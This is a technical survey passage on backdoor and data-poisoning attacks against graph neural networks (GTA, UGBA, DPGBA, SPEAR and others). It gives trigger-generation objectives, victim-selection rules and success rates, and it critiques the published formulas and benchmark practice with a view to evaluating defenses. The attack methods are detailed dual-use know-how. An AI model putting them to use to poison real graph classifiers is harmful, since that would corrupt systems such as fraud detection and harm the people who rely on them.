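In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) argue that a fixed trigger is less effective because it isn't adapted to the graph it goes into, and easier to detect because every poisoned graph shares it. Their attack, GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), generates a trigger's edges and node features to suit each graph.

The original GTA doesn't poison a dataset. The attacker takes a pre-trained GNN, changes its weights and releases it. A user then adds a small classifier on top and fine-tunes the whole system for their own task. The attacker doesn't know the classifier or the fine-tuning method, but has a sample of data from the user's task, usually 1% of it. Because the attacker can't see the final predictions, GTA works on the vectors that the GNN produces for whole graphs:

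$$\min_{g}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g),\, g\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g),$$

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(m(G; g)) - f_\theta(G') \big\|_2, \qquad \ell_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_0}(G) \big\|_2 .$$

In $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, $G$ is a graph from another class, $G'$ is a graph from the target class, and $m(G; g)$ is $G$ with the trigger $g$ inserted into it. Minimizing this loss moves triggered graphs close to target-class graphs. The second loss, $\ell_{\text{ret}}$, keeps the altered model $f_\theta$ close to the original model $f_{\theta_0}$ on the attacker's clean graphs.

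As printed, these formulas leave the original model unchanged, because $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ contains only clean graphs and the original model already brings it to zero. The attacker would then only be searching for triggers that fool a clean GNN, which are adversarial examples. Xi and colleagues clearly intend the model to change, since they attribute the success of larger triggers to the altered GNN's ability to distinguish triggered graphs from clean ones. Anyone reimplementing GTA should check that triggered graphs enter the model's training loss.

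The generator starts from the subgraph $s$ that the trigger will overwrite. An attention network like GAT turns every node $i$ of $s$ into a vector $z_i$. The trigger connects nodes $i$ and $j$ if the cosine similarity of $W_c z_i$ and $W_c z_j$ is at least 0.5, and node $i$ gets the features $\sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$, where $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ are trainable. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Update the model by gradient descent on $\ell_{\text{ret}}$.
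2. Update the generator by gradient descent on $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, using the model as it would be one step later.
3. In each graph, find the subgraph that needs the fewest edge changes to match the new trigger, and overwrite that one from now on.

About every 20 rounds, the attacker fully retrains the model with the current triggers, because many small updates can drift from what full training would produce.

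Xi and colleagues compared GTA, which fits the trigger to each graph, with two simpler versions. One used a fully connected subgraph whose nodes shared a single learned feature vector, and the other learned one trigger, edges and features included, for all graphs. The attacker had 1% of the data. For a GCN pre-trained on toxicity data and transferred to a task about compounds active against AIDS, the ASRs were 89.4% for the fully connected subgraph, 95.5% for the single learned trigger and 98.0% for GTA. In the opposite direction they were 80.2%, 85.5% and 99.8%. Fitting the trigger to each graph added 2.5 points over the single learned trigger in the first direction and 14.3 in the second.

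For node classification, the attacker has access to the graph and the classifier and overwrites a subgraph to change the classifier's predictions for nearby nodes. GTA's attack success rate was 89.7% on a Bitcoin transaction network and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages. These rates include nodes that are only near a trigger, so they aren't comparable with rates for nodes that receive their own trigger.

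Later node-classification papers keep GTA's name and generator but change most of the rest of the attack. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced UGBA, uses a version of GTA that poisons the training graph by attaching a generated subgraph to each randomly chosen victim node, and tunes the generator on a surrogate GCN. A benchmark that runs this version should describe it as an adaptation of GTA.

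### Overwriting edges or attaching nodes

SBA and the original GTA overwrite existing connections, whereas UGBA and DPGBA attach new nodes.

Overwriting suits graph classification because the attacker often supplies the entire graph and can rewire it freely. The number of nodes stays the same, and the attacker needs no new features if the dataset derives them from node degrees. Small graphs are a problem because they can have fewer nodes than the trigger. Zhang and colleagues replace such graphs entirely with the trigger, which leaves none of the original graph to classify.

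In node classification, the existing nodes usually belong to other people. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* argues that an attacker can't realistically edit those nodes or their links, but can create fake accounts and connect them to a user. This argument is more convincing for networks where anyone can follow anyone than for those where the other person has to accept. Overwriting existing links would also delete edges that the GNN uses to classify nearby nodes, which could lower clean accuracy.

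Attaching new nodes also gives the attacker more control over features. In the running example, one new neighbor with extreme features flipped the prediction to class B. Rewiring edges among $v$, $a$ and $b$ cannot do this, because every average of their features has a larger first number than second.

*BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) applies attachment to graph classification and plants several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target class. For each target class, the attacker generates an Erdős–Rényi subgraph as the trigger and selects 5% of the training graphs from every other class. The attacker then connects the trigger by a single edge to one random node in each selected graph and relabels the graph as the target class. If the dataset has node features, the trigger nodes get random values between the smallest and largest feature values. The table compares attachment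 with overwriting for three target classes on a GCN, using ENZYMES, two collections of Reddit graphs, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 images converted to graphs.

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | Overwriting: three ASRs | Overwriting: clean accuracy | Attaching: three ASRs | Attaching: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.60% | 2.50%, 21.90%, 78.12% | 18.06% | 99.82%, 99.94%, 99.85% | 90.50% |
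| CIFAR-10 | 52.56% | 99.26%, 99.00%, 99.52% | 51.67% | 99.95%, 99.89%, 99.94% | 51.81% |
| ENZYMES | 59.17% | 19.80%, 14.00%, 75.49% | 25.00% | 93.07%, 89.00%, 94.11% | 55.83% |
| Reddit-12k | 49.64% | 58.49%, 87.00%, 57.14% | 48.72% | 99.64%, 98.76%, 98.72% | 49.14% |
| Reddit-5k | 56.56% | 64.04%, 82.29%, 37.36% | 56.46% | 98.85%, 99.25%, 96.38% | 56.26% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that overwriting can't support several targets because the triggers interfere with one another and distort the graphs, but overwriting planted all three backdoors on CIFAR-10. Interference is also a hard way to explain the MNIST result, where clean accuracy dropped from 90.60% to 18.06%. Three targets poison about 13.5% of the training graphs, so even a GCN that couldn't see the triggers would do best by predicting the correct class. The drop looks more like a failed training run.

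The comparison also favors attaching because Khan and colleagues used the same settings for both methods, including a trigger density for the Reddit graphs that they had chosen by cross-validation for their own attack. A fairer test would tune each method separately.

Khan and colleagues put triggers into the whole test set, including graphs that already belong to the target class. This hardly matters for an ASR of 99.9%, but it does for low ASRs. Random guessing on the six classes of ENZYMES would give an ASR of about 17%, so an ASR of 14.00% means the trigger had no visible effect.

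The largest test used all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets. The mean ASR was 99.87%, and clean accuracy fell from 52.56% to 49.43%. Each class supplied 5% of its graphs to each of the other nine targets, so about 45% of all training graphs carried a false label. A single contributor could not plant nearly that many, but the result shows how easily the GCN learned to separate triggered graphs from clean ones.

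Varying the number of edges between trigger and host from one to five made almost no difference, with every ASR above 99.8%. This is probably because the GNN pools all the nodes into one vector. A CIFAR-10 trigger has about 24 nodes and the average host graph has 118, so the trigger makes up about 17% of the pooled nodes and would affect the vector even without an edge. In node classification, the trigger can affect the victim node only through an edge.

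### UGBA: chosen victims and similar neighbors

UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) addresses two weaknesses of the adapted SBA and GTA. First, they need many victims on a large graph. With 80 victims on OGB-arxiv, GTA reached an ASR of 37.4% and SBA less than 0.1%. Second, they connect nodes with very different features, so a defender can remove many trigger edges by deleting links between dissimilar nodes.

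To choose victims, the attacker first trains a GCN on the labeled nodes and takes the vector $h_v$ that it computes for each unlabeled node. They then group the nodes predicted to be in each non-target class into clusters and score each node by

$$m(v) = \| h_v - h_c \|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v),$$

where $h_c$ is the center of $v$'s cluster and $\deg(v)$ is its number of neighbors. Nodes near a center are typical of many others. High-degree nodes are poor victims because a false label there affects many neighbors and lowers clean accuracy. By this reasoning, the attacker wants the lowest scores, but the paper's text tells them to take the highest. An implementation that follows the text literally would choose unusual, well-connected nodes.

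A small neural network then reads the features of a victim $v$ and outputs the features and edges of its trigger $g_v$. Let $f_s$ be the surrogate GCN with weights $\theta_s$, and $\theta_g$ the generator's weights. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \sum_{v} \ell\big(f_{s}(v + g_v),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{v}\ \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\big(0,\ T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\big),$$

$$\text{where } \theta_s = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{u\ \text{labeled}} \ell\big(f_\theta(u),\, y_u\big) + \sum_{v\ \text{victim}} \ell\big(f_\theta(v + g_v),\, y_t\big).$$

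Here $v + g_v$ is node $v$ with its trigger attached, and $E_v$ contains the trigger's own edges and the edge that joins it to $v$. The first term rewards triggers that move nodes into the target class. It covers all the nodes of the training graph so the generator also works on nodes the attacker hasn't poisoned. The second term penalizes any trigger edge whose endpoints have cosine similarity below a threshold $T$. The last line trains the surrogate on the poisoned data, as the victim will later train the real model. Unlike GTA's printed objective, this line explicitly includes the triggered examples.

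UGBA alternates five updates of the surrogate with one update of the generator, because solving the inner problem exactly would mean retraining the surrogate after every change to the generator. It treats the surrogate, a two-layer GCN with 32 hidden units, as fixed during the generator's update. The similarity threshold is 0.5 on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, where connected nodes are more alike. Training UGBA for 200 epochs on OGB-arxiv took 41.8 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 37.7 seconds for GTA, so retraining the generator for every repetition takes little time.

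At test time, the attacker runs the trained generator on each node they want to misclassify, so they need to know that node's features. SBA doesn't require those features because it uses the same trigger for every node.

### DPGBA: triggers that resemble clean nodes

The penalty in UGBA has a gap, because cosine similarity depends on the direction of a feature vector and ignores its length. Take a trigger node with features $(5,\ 8.66)$. Its cosine similarity to $v = (1.0,\ 0.0)$ is 0.5, so with $T = 0.5$ the penalty is zero. After attachment, the average over $v$, $a$, $b$ and the trigger node is

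$$\frac{(2.7,\ 0.3) + (5,\ 8.66)}{4} \approx (1.93,\ 2.24),$$

and the prediction flips to class B. A node with the same direction and one tenth of the length, $(0.5,\ 0.87)$, gives $(0.80,\ 0.29)$ and leaves the prediction at A. The generator can therefore satisfy the penalty and still succeed by making features unusually large. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that the trigger nodes of both GTA and UGBA on Pubmed lie far from the clean nodes in feature space, which makes them easy targets for outlier detection.

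Their attack, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), adds a detector $f_d$ that tries to tell clean nodes from trigger nodes. The detector and the generator train against each other:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{u \in V_s} \log f_d(u) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big).$$

The detector raises $\mathcal{L}_D$ by giving clean nodes high scores and triggers low ones, and the generator lowers it by producing triggers that the detector scores as clean. The set $V_s$ excludes unusual clean nodes because otherwise triggers that resemble the dataset's outliers could also score as clean. To build $V_s$, the attacker trains an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each node, and keeps the nodes whose reconstruction error is below a threshold.

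A trigger that looks ordinary has less power to move a prediction, so DPGBA adds two terms to recover the lost strength. One weights each node's attack loss by how hard the node is to flip:

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \sum_{v} e^{-p_v}\, \ell\big(f_s(v + g_v),\, y_t\big),$$

where $p_v$ is the surrogate's current probability that the triggered node belongs to the target class. A node that still resists has a weight near 1, and one that has flipped completely has a weight of 0.37. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_E$, acts on the surrogate's internal vectors. It rewards triggers that make all triggered nodes similar to one another and closer to target-class nodes than to the rest. The full problem is

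$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_D + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_E,$$

with the surrogate trained on the poisoned graph as in UGBA. Zhang and Dai print $\mathcal{L}_E$ with cosine similarities directly inside a logarithm, which is undefined when a similarity is negative. Losses of this kind usually exponentiate the similarities first, so a reimplementation needs to settle this detail.

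DPGBA picks its victim nodes at random and otherwise assumes the same attacker as UGBA, who sees the training graph but not the target model. On Flickr, raising $\alpha$ lowered the undefended ASR and raising $\beta$ increased it. Zhang and Dai recommend setting $\alpha$ to at least 1 and keeping $\beta$ close to $\alpha$. The detector doesn't check whether a trigger node suits its particular victim, which is consistent with the low feature-based homophily of DPGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv.

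### Success rates without a defense

Zhang and Dai ran all four attacks with three-node triggers and a GCN surrogate, and averaged the results over five runs each on GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. Both versions of SBA attach one fixed Erdős–Rényi subgraph to every victim. SBA-Samp copies the trigger's features from randomly chosen real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the real nodes' mean and variance.

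| Graph | Victims | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 33.8% | 34.4% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Flickr | 160 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 36.0% | 43.4% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% |

SBA performs much worse than the learned attacks on every graph. Its trigger nodes have ordinary features, so they add little to what the victim's neighbors already contribute. If three nodes with the average features $(0.85,\ 0.15)$ attach to $v$ in the running example, the representation of $v$ moves only from $(0.90,\ 0.10)$ to $(0.875,\ 0.125)$. The learned attacks differ much less from one another, and their ranking changes from graph to graph. UGBA leads on OGB-arxiv and ties with DPGBA on Pubmed.

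Even the modest SBA figures overstate its effect. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* reports a 30.43% success rate for SBA-Samp on Pubmed. With edges between dissimilar nodes removed, along with those nodes' labels, SBA-Samp, SBA-Gen and GTA all ended at about 22%. Because the three attacks are so different, this common rate is probably the share of nodes that the GNN puts in the target class anyway. If so, correcting for a clean model's predictions reduces SBA-Samp from 30% to about 11% and GTA from 87% to about 83%.

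The zeros on Flickr have a different cause. Even if the trigger had no effect, a GNN's ordinary mistakes would put a few of the roughly 8,900 triggered nodes in class 0, the target class. An ASR of exactly zero on three architectures therefore suggests that these models never predict class 0 on Flickr without a strong trigger. A benchmark should repeat the attack with other target classes before concluding that SBA can't work on this graph.

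Averaging over architectures hides some failures. On OGB-arxiv with 160 victims, GTA reached 75.2% against GCN, 55.5% against GraphSAGE and 94.3% against GAT. On Flickr it reached 99.9% against GCN but 66.2% against GAT. The standard deviation for GAT was 34.9 points, so some runs must have largely failed. Results for each architecture also show how well a trigger transfers from the surrogate, which here was always a GCN.

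Published baseline results may not be independent of one another. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* reports an ASR of 99.9 ± 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 45.0 ± 0.3% for GTA against GCN on Flickr, using 80 victims. Zhang and Dai report the same figures with 160 victims, and several other entries also match. The papers share three authors, so some results were probably carried over, and it isn't certain whether they were obtained with 80 or 160 victims.

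Results can also vary between runs of the same attack. The UGBA paper tested SBA-Samp on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 victims in two experiments that it describes as having the same settings, and the ASR was 75.5% in one and 61.0% in the other. SBA-Gen's ASR differed by a similar amount, while GTA's was 94.8% both times. SBA depends on one random draw of three nodes and their features, so a benchmark should also redraw the trigger in each repetition.

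Yang and colleagues use the same numbers of victims and the same trigger size as Zhang and Dai, and they tune each attack until it is strong before they apply any defense. Tuning first is a good rule for every attack in a benchmark, because otherwise a defense may get credit for stopping an attack that was already failing.

A benchmark with SBA as its only attack could make defenses look better or worse than they are. On Flickr, every defense would score an ASR of 0.00%, even one that did nothing. A useful defense could also look worthless. When Zhang and Dai removed the 3% of nodes on Pubmed that looked most like outliers, SBA-Samp's ASR only fell from 30.4% to 29.6%, but GTA's fell from 86.6% to zero and UGBA's from 92.3% to zero.

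## How to add feature-trigger attacks

SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all change edges, so a benchmark with only these four would favor defenses that look for suspicious edges. Two node classification attacks that use feature triggers would reduce this bias. One writes a fixed value into chosen feature dimensions and is easy to implement. The other, SPEAR, learns a different trigger for each node.

### Fixed values in chosen dimensions

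*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* introduced a simple feature-trigger attack. On Cora and Citeseer, each feature is 1 if a document contains a certain word and 0 otherwise. The attacker sets 10% of the feature dimensions to 1 in every victim node and gives the node the target label. The victims were 15% of the labeled training nodes, or about 81 documents on Cora. With randomly chosen dimensions, the ASR against a GAT was 86.01% on Cora and 96.35% on Citeseer, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Choosing the dimensions by their importance to the prediction made little difference.

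This trigger adds about 143 words on Cora, where an average document has about 18, so the model may have learned only that documents with many words belong to the target class. Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, halved the trigger to 5% of the dimensions, which is still about 72 words.

Many implementations scale each document's features to sum to 1. If the attacker inserts the trigger before this step, the weight of each original word falls from 1/18 to about 1/160. If the attacker inserts it afterwards, each trigger entry is 18 times as large as an ordinary one. A benchmark should state whether it inserts the trigger before or after scaling.

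The attack can serve as a baseline for feature triggers, as SBA does for subgraph triggers. For a fair comparison with SPEAR, both attacks should use the same number of victims and change the same number of feature dimensions.

### Why no new edge is needed

Because of a GCN's self-edges, a node's own features enter its update with weight $1/\tilde{d}_v$. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to $x_v$, the first layer passes on $\delta W / \tilde{d}_v$ at $v$ itself. The neighbors of $v$ also receive a share of $\delta$ and send part of it back in the second layer. Without trained weights and nonlinear steps, the total weight of $v$'s own features after two layers is

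$$\pi_{vv} = \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_v} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_u}.$$

In the running example, where $a$ and $b$ connect only to $v$, this is $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.44$. Raising $v$'s second feature from 0 to 10 therefore adds about 4.4 to the second number of its representation.

The weight falls slowly as a node gains neighbors. If $v$ has 20 neighbors with four edges each, the weight is about 0.19. By the same calculation, a single attached trigger node has a weight of 0.27 when $v$ has two ordinary neighbors and 0.08 when it has 20. Feature triggers may therefore lose less of their effect than subgraph triggers on high-degree nodes, which a benchmark could test by reporting ASR by degree. The calculation doesn't show which attack is stronger, because real subgraph triggers have several nodes and the model's trained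 weights also affect each node's influence.

Feature triggers also affect neighboring nodes sooner. In the example, the first layer passes $\delta$ to neighbor $a$ with weight $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, more than the $1/3$ that $v$ receives. An attached node affects $a$ only in the second layer.

### SPEAR: choosing the victims

Ding and colleagues first train a two-layer GCN on the clean labeled nodes and use it to predict the classes of the unlabeled ones. They measure how uncertain each prediction is by its entropy,

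$$H(v) = -\sum_c p_{v,c} \log p_{v,c},$$

where $p_{v,c}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and three nearly equal ones give about 1.10. The attacker picks the most uncertain nodes in each predicted class, with the same number from every class.

The features of a confidently classified node point strongly to its true class, so they compete with the trigger and make the false label harder to learn. This effect is weaker for nodes classified with low confidence. UGBA instead favors typical nodes near the center of a cluster.

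The printed formula takes an equal share of victim nodes from every class, including the target class. On Pubmed, which has three classes, a third of the victims would then be nodes that the model already assigns to the target class. The model probably learns little about the trigger from them, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check whether to leave them out.

### SPEAR: choosing the dimensions

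The attacker next ranks the feature dimensions by how much they help the clean GCN. Let $r(S)$ be the model's predictive power when it sees only the features in a set $S$, measured as a constant minus its loss on the labeled nodes. With $d$ features in total, the importance of feature $m$ is

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni m} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( r(S \cup \{m\}) - r(S) \big).$$

This is a Shapley value, the average gain in $r$ from adding feature $m$ to each possible set of other features. Suppose there are two features, and $r$ is 0 with neither, 0.6 with the first alone, 0.2 with the second alone and 0.7 with both. The first feature adds 0.6 when it is alone and 0.5 when the second is already present, so its importance is 0.55. The second feature's importance is 0.15.

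Cora has 1,443 features in this version, so the formula has $2^{1442}$ terms per feature and implementations have to estimate it from a sample of sets. The attacker then removes any dimensions they can't change and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to 2% of all dimensions, with a minimum of five. That gives about 29 dimensions on Cora, 10 on Pubmed and 5 on OGB-arxiv.

Every victim carries the trigger in the same dimensions, which helps the model connect it with the target class. When Ding and colleagues chose the dimensions at random instead, the ASR was lower, and the gap was larger on graphs with more features.

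### SPEAR: crafting the values

A small neural network, the generator $T$, computes the values. Its input is $h_v$, a summary of the features around $v$ that the surrogate GCN produces, and the attacker adds its output to the node's features:

$$\tau_v = x_v + T(h_v), \qquad T(h_v) = 0 \text{ outside the chosen dimensions.}$$

As in UGBA, training alternates between updating the surrogate on the poisoned graph and updating the generator so that triggered nodes move into the target class. The generator's loss has a second term, which should keep $\tau_v$ similar to $x_v$:

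$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{v\ \text{victim}} -\log\Big(1 + \alpha\big(1 - \cos(x_v, \tau_v)\big)\Big).$$

As printed, this term is zero when the vectors point the same way and becomes more negative as they diverge, so minimizing it encourages large changes. Removing the minus sign gives the behavior that Ding and colleagues describe. Anyone using their code should check which sign it uses.

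Replacing the neighborhood summary with the node's own features lowered the ASR by 22.47 points on Cora, 4.48 on Pubmed and 1.14 on OGB-arxiv. Ding and colleagues suggest that the summary helps most on Cora because its connected nodes are so alike, but the measurements below show that connected nodes have less similar features on Cora than on OGB-arxiv. The neighbors may instead add more information on Cora because its documents contain few words.

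Training the generator took about 8 seconds on Pubmed, compared with 392 seconds for DPGBA. The 8 seconds don't seem to include ranking the feature dimensions, so a benchmark should time that step as well.

### The two families without a defense

Pan and colleagues ran SPEAR and three subgraph attacks against the same GCN, with the same number of victims for each attack. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) without a defense.

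| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.78% | 97.40% | 100.00% | 92.72% |
| UGBA | 99.63% | 99.52% | 98.83% | 99.14% |
| DPGBA | 96.61% | 99.03% | 99.98% | 96.75% |
| SPEAR | 97.27% | 92.84% | 100.00% | 96.56% |

SPEAR is about as strong as the subgraph attacks on three of the four graphs. GTA and SPEAR differ by 2.5 points on Cora, which is six or seven test nodes per run. On Pubmed, SPEAR trails the others by 4.6 to 6.7 points, too much to attribute to sampling error. But in Ding and colleagues' own runs, SPEAR came second on Pubmed with 95.03%, behind DPGBA's 95.64%, and had the highest ASR on Cora. Without a defense, neither feature-trigger nor subgraph attacks are clearly stronger. They differ under defenses built for graphs, most of which SPEAR gets past.

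Ding and colleagues' figures for the other attacks need some care. They report an ASR of only 1.72% for GTA against a GAT on OGB-arxiv, but 94.86% for SBA with generated features. Pan and colleagues measured 90.69% for GTA in the same setting, so Ding and colleagues may have swapped the two entries or had a failed run. SPEAR transferred well in Ding and colleagues' tests, with ASRs between 96.86% and 97.93% on OGB-arxiv against GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

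Pan and colleagues compare attacks with equal numbers of victims, but the size of the change differs. On OGB-arxiv, a three-node subgraph trigger lets the attacker choose 384 feature values plus the trigger's edges, while SPEAR changes five feature values. However, SPEAR's budget limits how many dimensions change, not how much each one changes.

### Feature-based homophily

Pan and colleagues' feature-based homophily is the cosine similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbors. It gives an idea of how far the values move. The table shows its average for clean nodes and for the victims of each attack.

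| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, subgraph attacks | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| Clean, SPEAR | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.320 | 0.814 |
| GTA victims | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.227 | 0.585 |
| UGBA victims | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.265 | 0.710 |
| DPGBA victims | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.525 |
| SPEAR victims | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.310 | 0.085 |

On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's victims are far less similar to their neighbors than UGBA's are. If the trigger is unrelated to the features of the node and its neighbors, and has $k$ times the norm of the node's original feature vector, it divides the similarity by $\sqrt{1 + k^2}$. A drop from 0.814 to 0.085 then requires $k$ to be about 9.5. This estimate is rough because the victims may have started with below-average similarity, but five dimensions have clearly changed a lot. The misprinted sign would encourage such changes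 if it is also in the code, and Pan and colleagues kept most of the official implementations' default settings.

The results for clean nodes support this. On OGB-arxiv, their average similarity is 0.02 lower under SPEAR than under the subgraph attacks. Only clean nodes next to a victim can be affected, and with 565 victims these should be about 5% of the graph at most. These nodes' similarity must have dropped by roughly 0.4 on average, so one altered neighbor was often enough to distort a node's whole neighborhood.

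On Flickr, SPEAR's victims score almost the same as clean nodes, but the attack succeeds every time. A feature trigger can therefore be strong even if its victims don't score low.

### What the homophily theorem assumes

Pan and colleagues also give a proof that under any effective graph backdoor attack, victims have lower feature-based homophily on average than clean nodes. The proof covers a GNN without nonlinear steps and relies on several strong assumptions. It also replaces cosine similarity with the inner product $\langle x_v, m_v \rangle$, where $m_v$ is the mean of the neighbors' features.

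One assumption is that clean nodes score, on average, at least as high as the whole graph. Under SPEAR, the graph contains only clean nodes and victims, so the overall average lies between the averages of these two groups. The clean average can match or exceed the overall average only if the victim average is no higher than the clean average. Apart from ties, the assumption is therefore equivalent to the conclusion that victims score lower than clean nodes on average.

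Another assumption is that the direction that moves a node toward the target class points away from its neighbors, so that $\langle w_{y_t} - \bar{w}_v,\ m_v \rangle$ is negative on average. This assumption is reasonable for victims from other classes but not for clean-label attacks. Xing and colleagues copy large feature values from one target-class node into others. On a homophilous graph, those nodes' neighbors mostly belong to the target class too, so the trigger could leave homophily unchanged or raise it.

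Pan and colleagues also assume that the rest of the trigger doesn't make a victim more similar to its neighbors, since that wouldn't help the attack. But an attacker who wants to avoid detection has a reason to increase this similarity, and a trigger can also increase it by accident. In the running example, $m_v = (0.85,\ 0.15)$, and raising $v$'s second feature from 0 to 10 flips the prediction. This change raises the inner product from 0.85 to 2.35, although it lowers the cosine similarity from 0.98 to 0.27.

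The fixed-value trigger on Cora is a more serious counterexample. It only turns zeros into ones, and the neighbors' average word counts are never negative, so a victim's inner product with that average can't fall. The victims in that study were a random sample of the training nodes, and the attack worked. The theorem as Pan and colleagues prove it therefore doesn't hold for every effective attack.

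For subgraph triggers, the proof assumes that the new edges lower the victims' similarity by some margin. The table gives better evidence. Across four dirty-label attacks, victims score lower than clean nodes in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.73. A benchmark should repeat the measurement for clean-label attacks and for triggers limited to binary values.

### What the attacker has to be able to edit

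An attacker who uses subgraph triggers has to create accounts and link them to each node they want misclassified. With a feature trigger, a fraudster only has to edit their own attributes at test time, which is easier. With either trigger, poisoning the training data is harder. The attacker has to alter dozens or hundreds of victim nodes and get false labels assigned to them, and with a feature trigger, those nodes must be accounts whose attributes the attacker controls. An attacker using SPEAR also needs to know the features of each node's neighbors, because its trigger generator uses them.

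Users can't edit some attributes, such as a count that the platform computes. Ding and colleagues simulated this by locking 95% of the feature dimensions. SPEAR kept an ASR of 95.20% on OGB-arxiv, while UGBA fell from about 97% to 69.55%. The test suits SPEAR, which uses only five dimensions. Fewer dimensions may be locked for a new account, since its creator can often fill in most of the profile.

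The type of feature matters too. On Cora, SPEAR's printed formula adds real numbers to binary features, so a defender could spot a victim from a value such as 0.4 without any statistical test. A benchmark should also report the ASR after rounding the triggered features to 0 or 1.

OGB-arxiv's features are continuous, but each vector is the average of the word embeddings in a paper's title and abstract. An author can choose the words but can't directly set the value of a single dimension. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so probably no abstract could produce a change nine times as long as the original vector. The ASRs on this graph therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the stored dataset directly.

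ABARC, the attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), has such limits. It keeps each changed value within the feature's normal range and type, and limits how dissimilar the result may be from the original. Its node-classification version also deletes edges, so that version isn't a pure feature trigger. An earlier feature-based attack described in the survey by Yang and colleagues isn't one either, because it also modifies the graph's structure.

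### Feature triggers for whole graphs

Feature triggers have been tested far less on graph classification than on node classification. Ding and colleagues evaluated SPEAR only on node classification. The 2021 study also used its feature trigger only for node classification, and used subgraph triggers for graph classification. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) still describes existing attacks on graph classification as relying on rare subgraphs. GTA sets node features but also rewires edges.

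The graph-classification version of ABARC is the main exception. It randomly picks a number of nodes that depends on the graph's size, then changes their features but no edges. Pooling makes this harder than attacking a single node. If the attacker adds 10 to one feature in five of a graph's 100 nodes, the average over all nodes rises by only 0.5. Dong and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between large changes to a few nodes and smaller changes to many. Their main result, an ASR above 94%, is for defended models, so it can't be compared directly with the undefended rates above.

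Some of the usual datasets can't support a feature trigger. Zhang and colleagues used each node's degree as its only feature, so an attacker who changed that number without changing the edges would create a mismatch that anyone could find by counting the node's edges. Testing feature triggers on whole graphs requires datasets whose features contain information that isn't already in the graph's structure.

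## Varying trigger size and poisoning budget

By default, SPEAR changes five feature values on OGB-arxiv, UGBA attaches three nodes, and SBA rewires 13 nodes of a Twitter graph. A gap between two attacks at their default settings can shrink or vanish at other settings, so a benchmark should run every attack at several trigger sizes and several poisoning budgets.

### Converting the units

The defaults that Zhang and colleagues chose for SBA (20% of the average graph's nodes, a density of 0.8 and 5% of the training graphs) come to these counts:

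| Dataset | Trigger nodes | Node pairs | Edges before (approx.) | Edges after (approx.) | Poisoned graphs | Of these, falsely labeled (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 22 | 11 |
| Twitter | 13 | 78 | 41 | 62 | 49 | 24 |
| COLLAB | 15 | 105 | 54 | 84 | 166 | 87 |

The "before" column assumes that randomly chosen nodes are as densely connected as the whole graph. The last column is about half the one before it because the attacker samples from all the training graphs, and about half of those already have the target label. A nominal 5% budget therefore gives false labels to only about 2.5% of the training graphs.

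Rounding also limits a size sweep on small graphs. The average Bitcoin graph has 11.5 nodes, so trigger sizes of 10%, 20% and 30% round up to two, three and four nodes. A two-node trigger is a single edge, which nearly every clean graph contains.

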